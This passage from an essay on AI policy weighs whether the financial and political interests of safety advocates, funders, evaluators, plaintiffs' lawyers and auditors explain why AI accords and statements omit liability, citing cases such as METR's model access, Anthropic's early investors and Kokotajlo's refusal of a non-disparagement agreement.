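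Whether leaving accountability out of a statement does any harm depends largely on whether politicians use the statement as a substitute for law. Nobody could have mistaken the one-sentence statement for a system of regulation, but the accord could be used in place of one, because Trump said the companies could police themselves and House Speaker Mike Johnson has preferred voluntary commitments to compulsory safeguards. The accord may prove a useful first draft if Congress passes a law anyway, but its lack of penalties will matter much more if Congress doesn't.

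### What advocates gain and lose

People who campaign about AI risk have interests too, whether they demand accountability or leave it out. An interest gives someone a reason to take a position, but to show that it caused the position, a critic would need more evidence, such as a change of view after a payment, a private message explaining the choice, or a demand that a funder had removed.

An evaluator that wants more access to AI models has a reason to avoid calling for penalties. METR needs a developer's permission to examine models that the public cannot use, and Amodei names it in his essay as a possible embedded evaluator. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators quite the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Yet there is no sign that wanting access has silenced METR, which has publicly asked for independent investigations of serious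 incidents. Hendrycks advises xAI for a symbolic salary of one dollar, but his organisation's political arm still sponsored SB 1047.

Some funders of AI safety work have owned shares in the companies it might restrict. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, invested in the same round, and Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety have both published statements that leave out liability, but both have also backed strong rules. Tallinn signed the pause letter, which asked Anthropic to stop training its most powerful models and called for liability. A critic could suspect that the funders' holdings explain the omissions, but this record is some evidence against that.

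OpenAI has had similar suspicions, and in 2025, during its legal dispute with Musk, it subpoenaed Encode about any connection with him. Calvin said Musk did not fund the group and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. Musk's interests were mixed, since he registered xAI in the month he signed the pause letter and a pause at OpenAI would have helped a new competitor catch up. That is a reason to examine his motives, but it doesn't affect whether developers should pay for harm.

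Advocates also gain from a text that both parties can support. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the superintelligence statement. In 2025, an organiser could reasonably have expected liability to divide them, because many Republicans have long wanted to limit lawsuits against companies. But Hawley is a Republican, and his liability bill has a Democratic co-sponsor. The bills since then suggest that including liability would have lost the statement fewer Republican signatures than expected.

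Lawyers have the most direct financial interest in liability. In American injury cases, the claimant's lawyer often takes about a third of what the client recovers. If the patients in the hospital case won $40 million, their lawyers' share would be more than $13 million. In 2021, a court awarded $97.5 million to three law firms for a $650 million settlement with Facebook over facial recognition. One of the firms, Edelson, represents the Raine family. These fee arrangements give lawyers a reason to favour broad liability and large damages. They also let families sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars when they could never pay a lawyer by the hour.

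Auditors and insurers would gain customers from a law that made their services compulsory. Trout, for example, works at an AI underwriting company. In 2024, critics of SB 1047 pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models and might have gained business under the bill. He gave up his shares, which removed the conflict of interest but did not show whether the audits in the bill would have worked.

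Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory of the *Right to Warn* letter, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back departing employees' shares. The letter's first principle asks every company to promise the same. Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but his estimates of the danger need the same checking as anyone else's.
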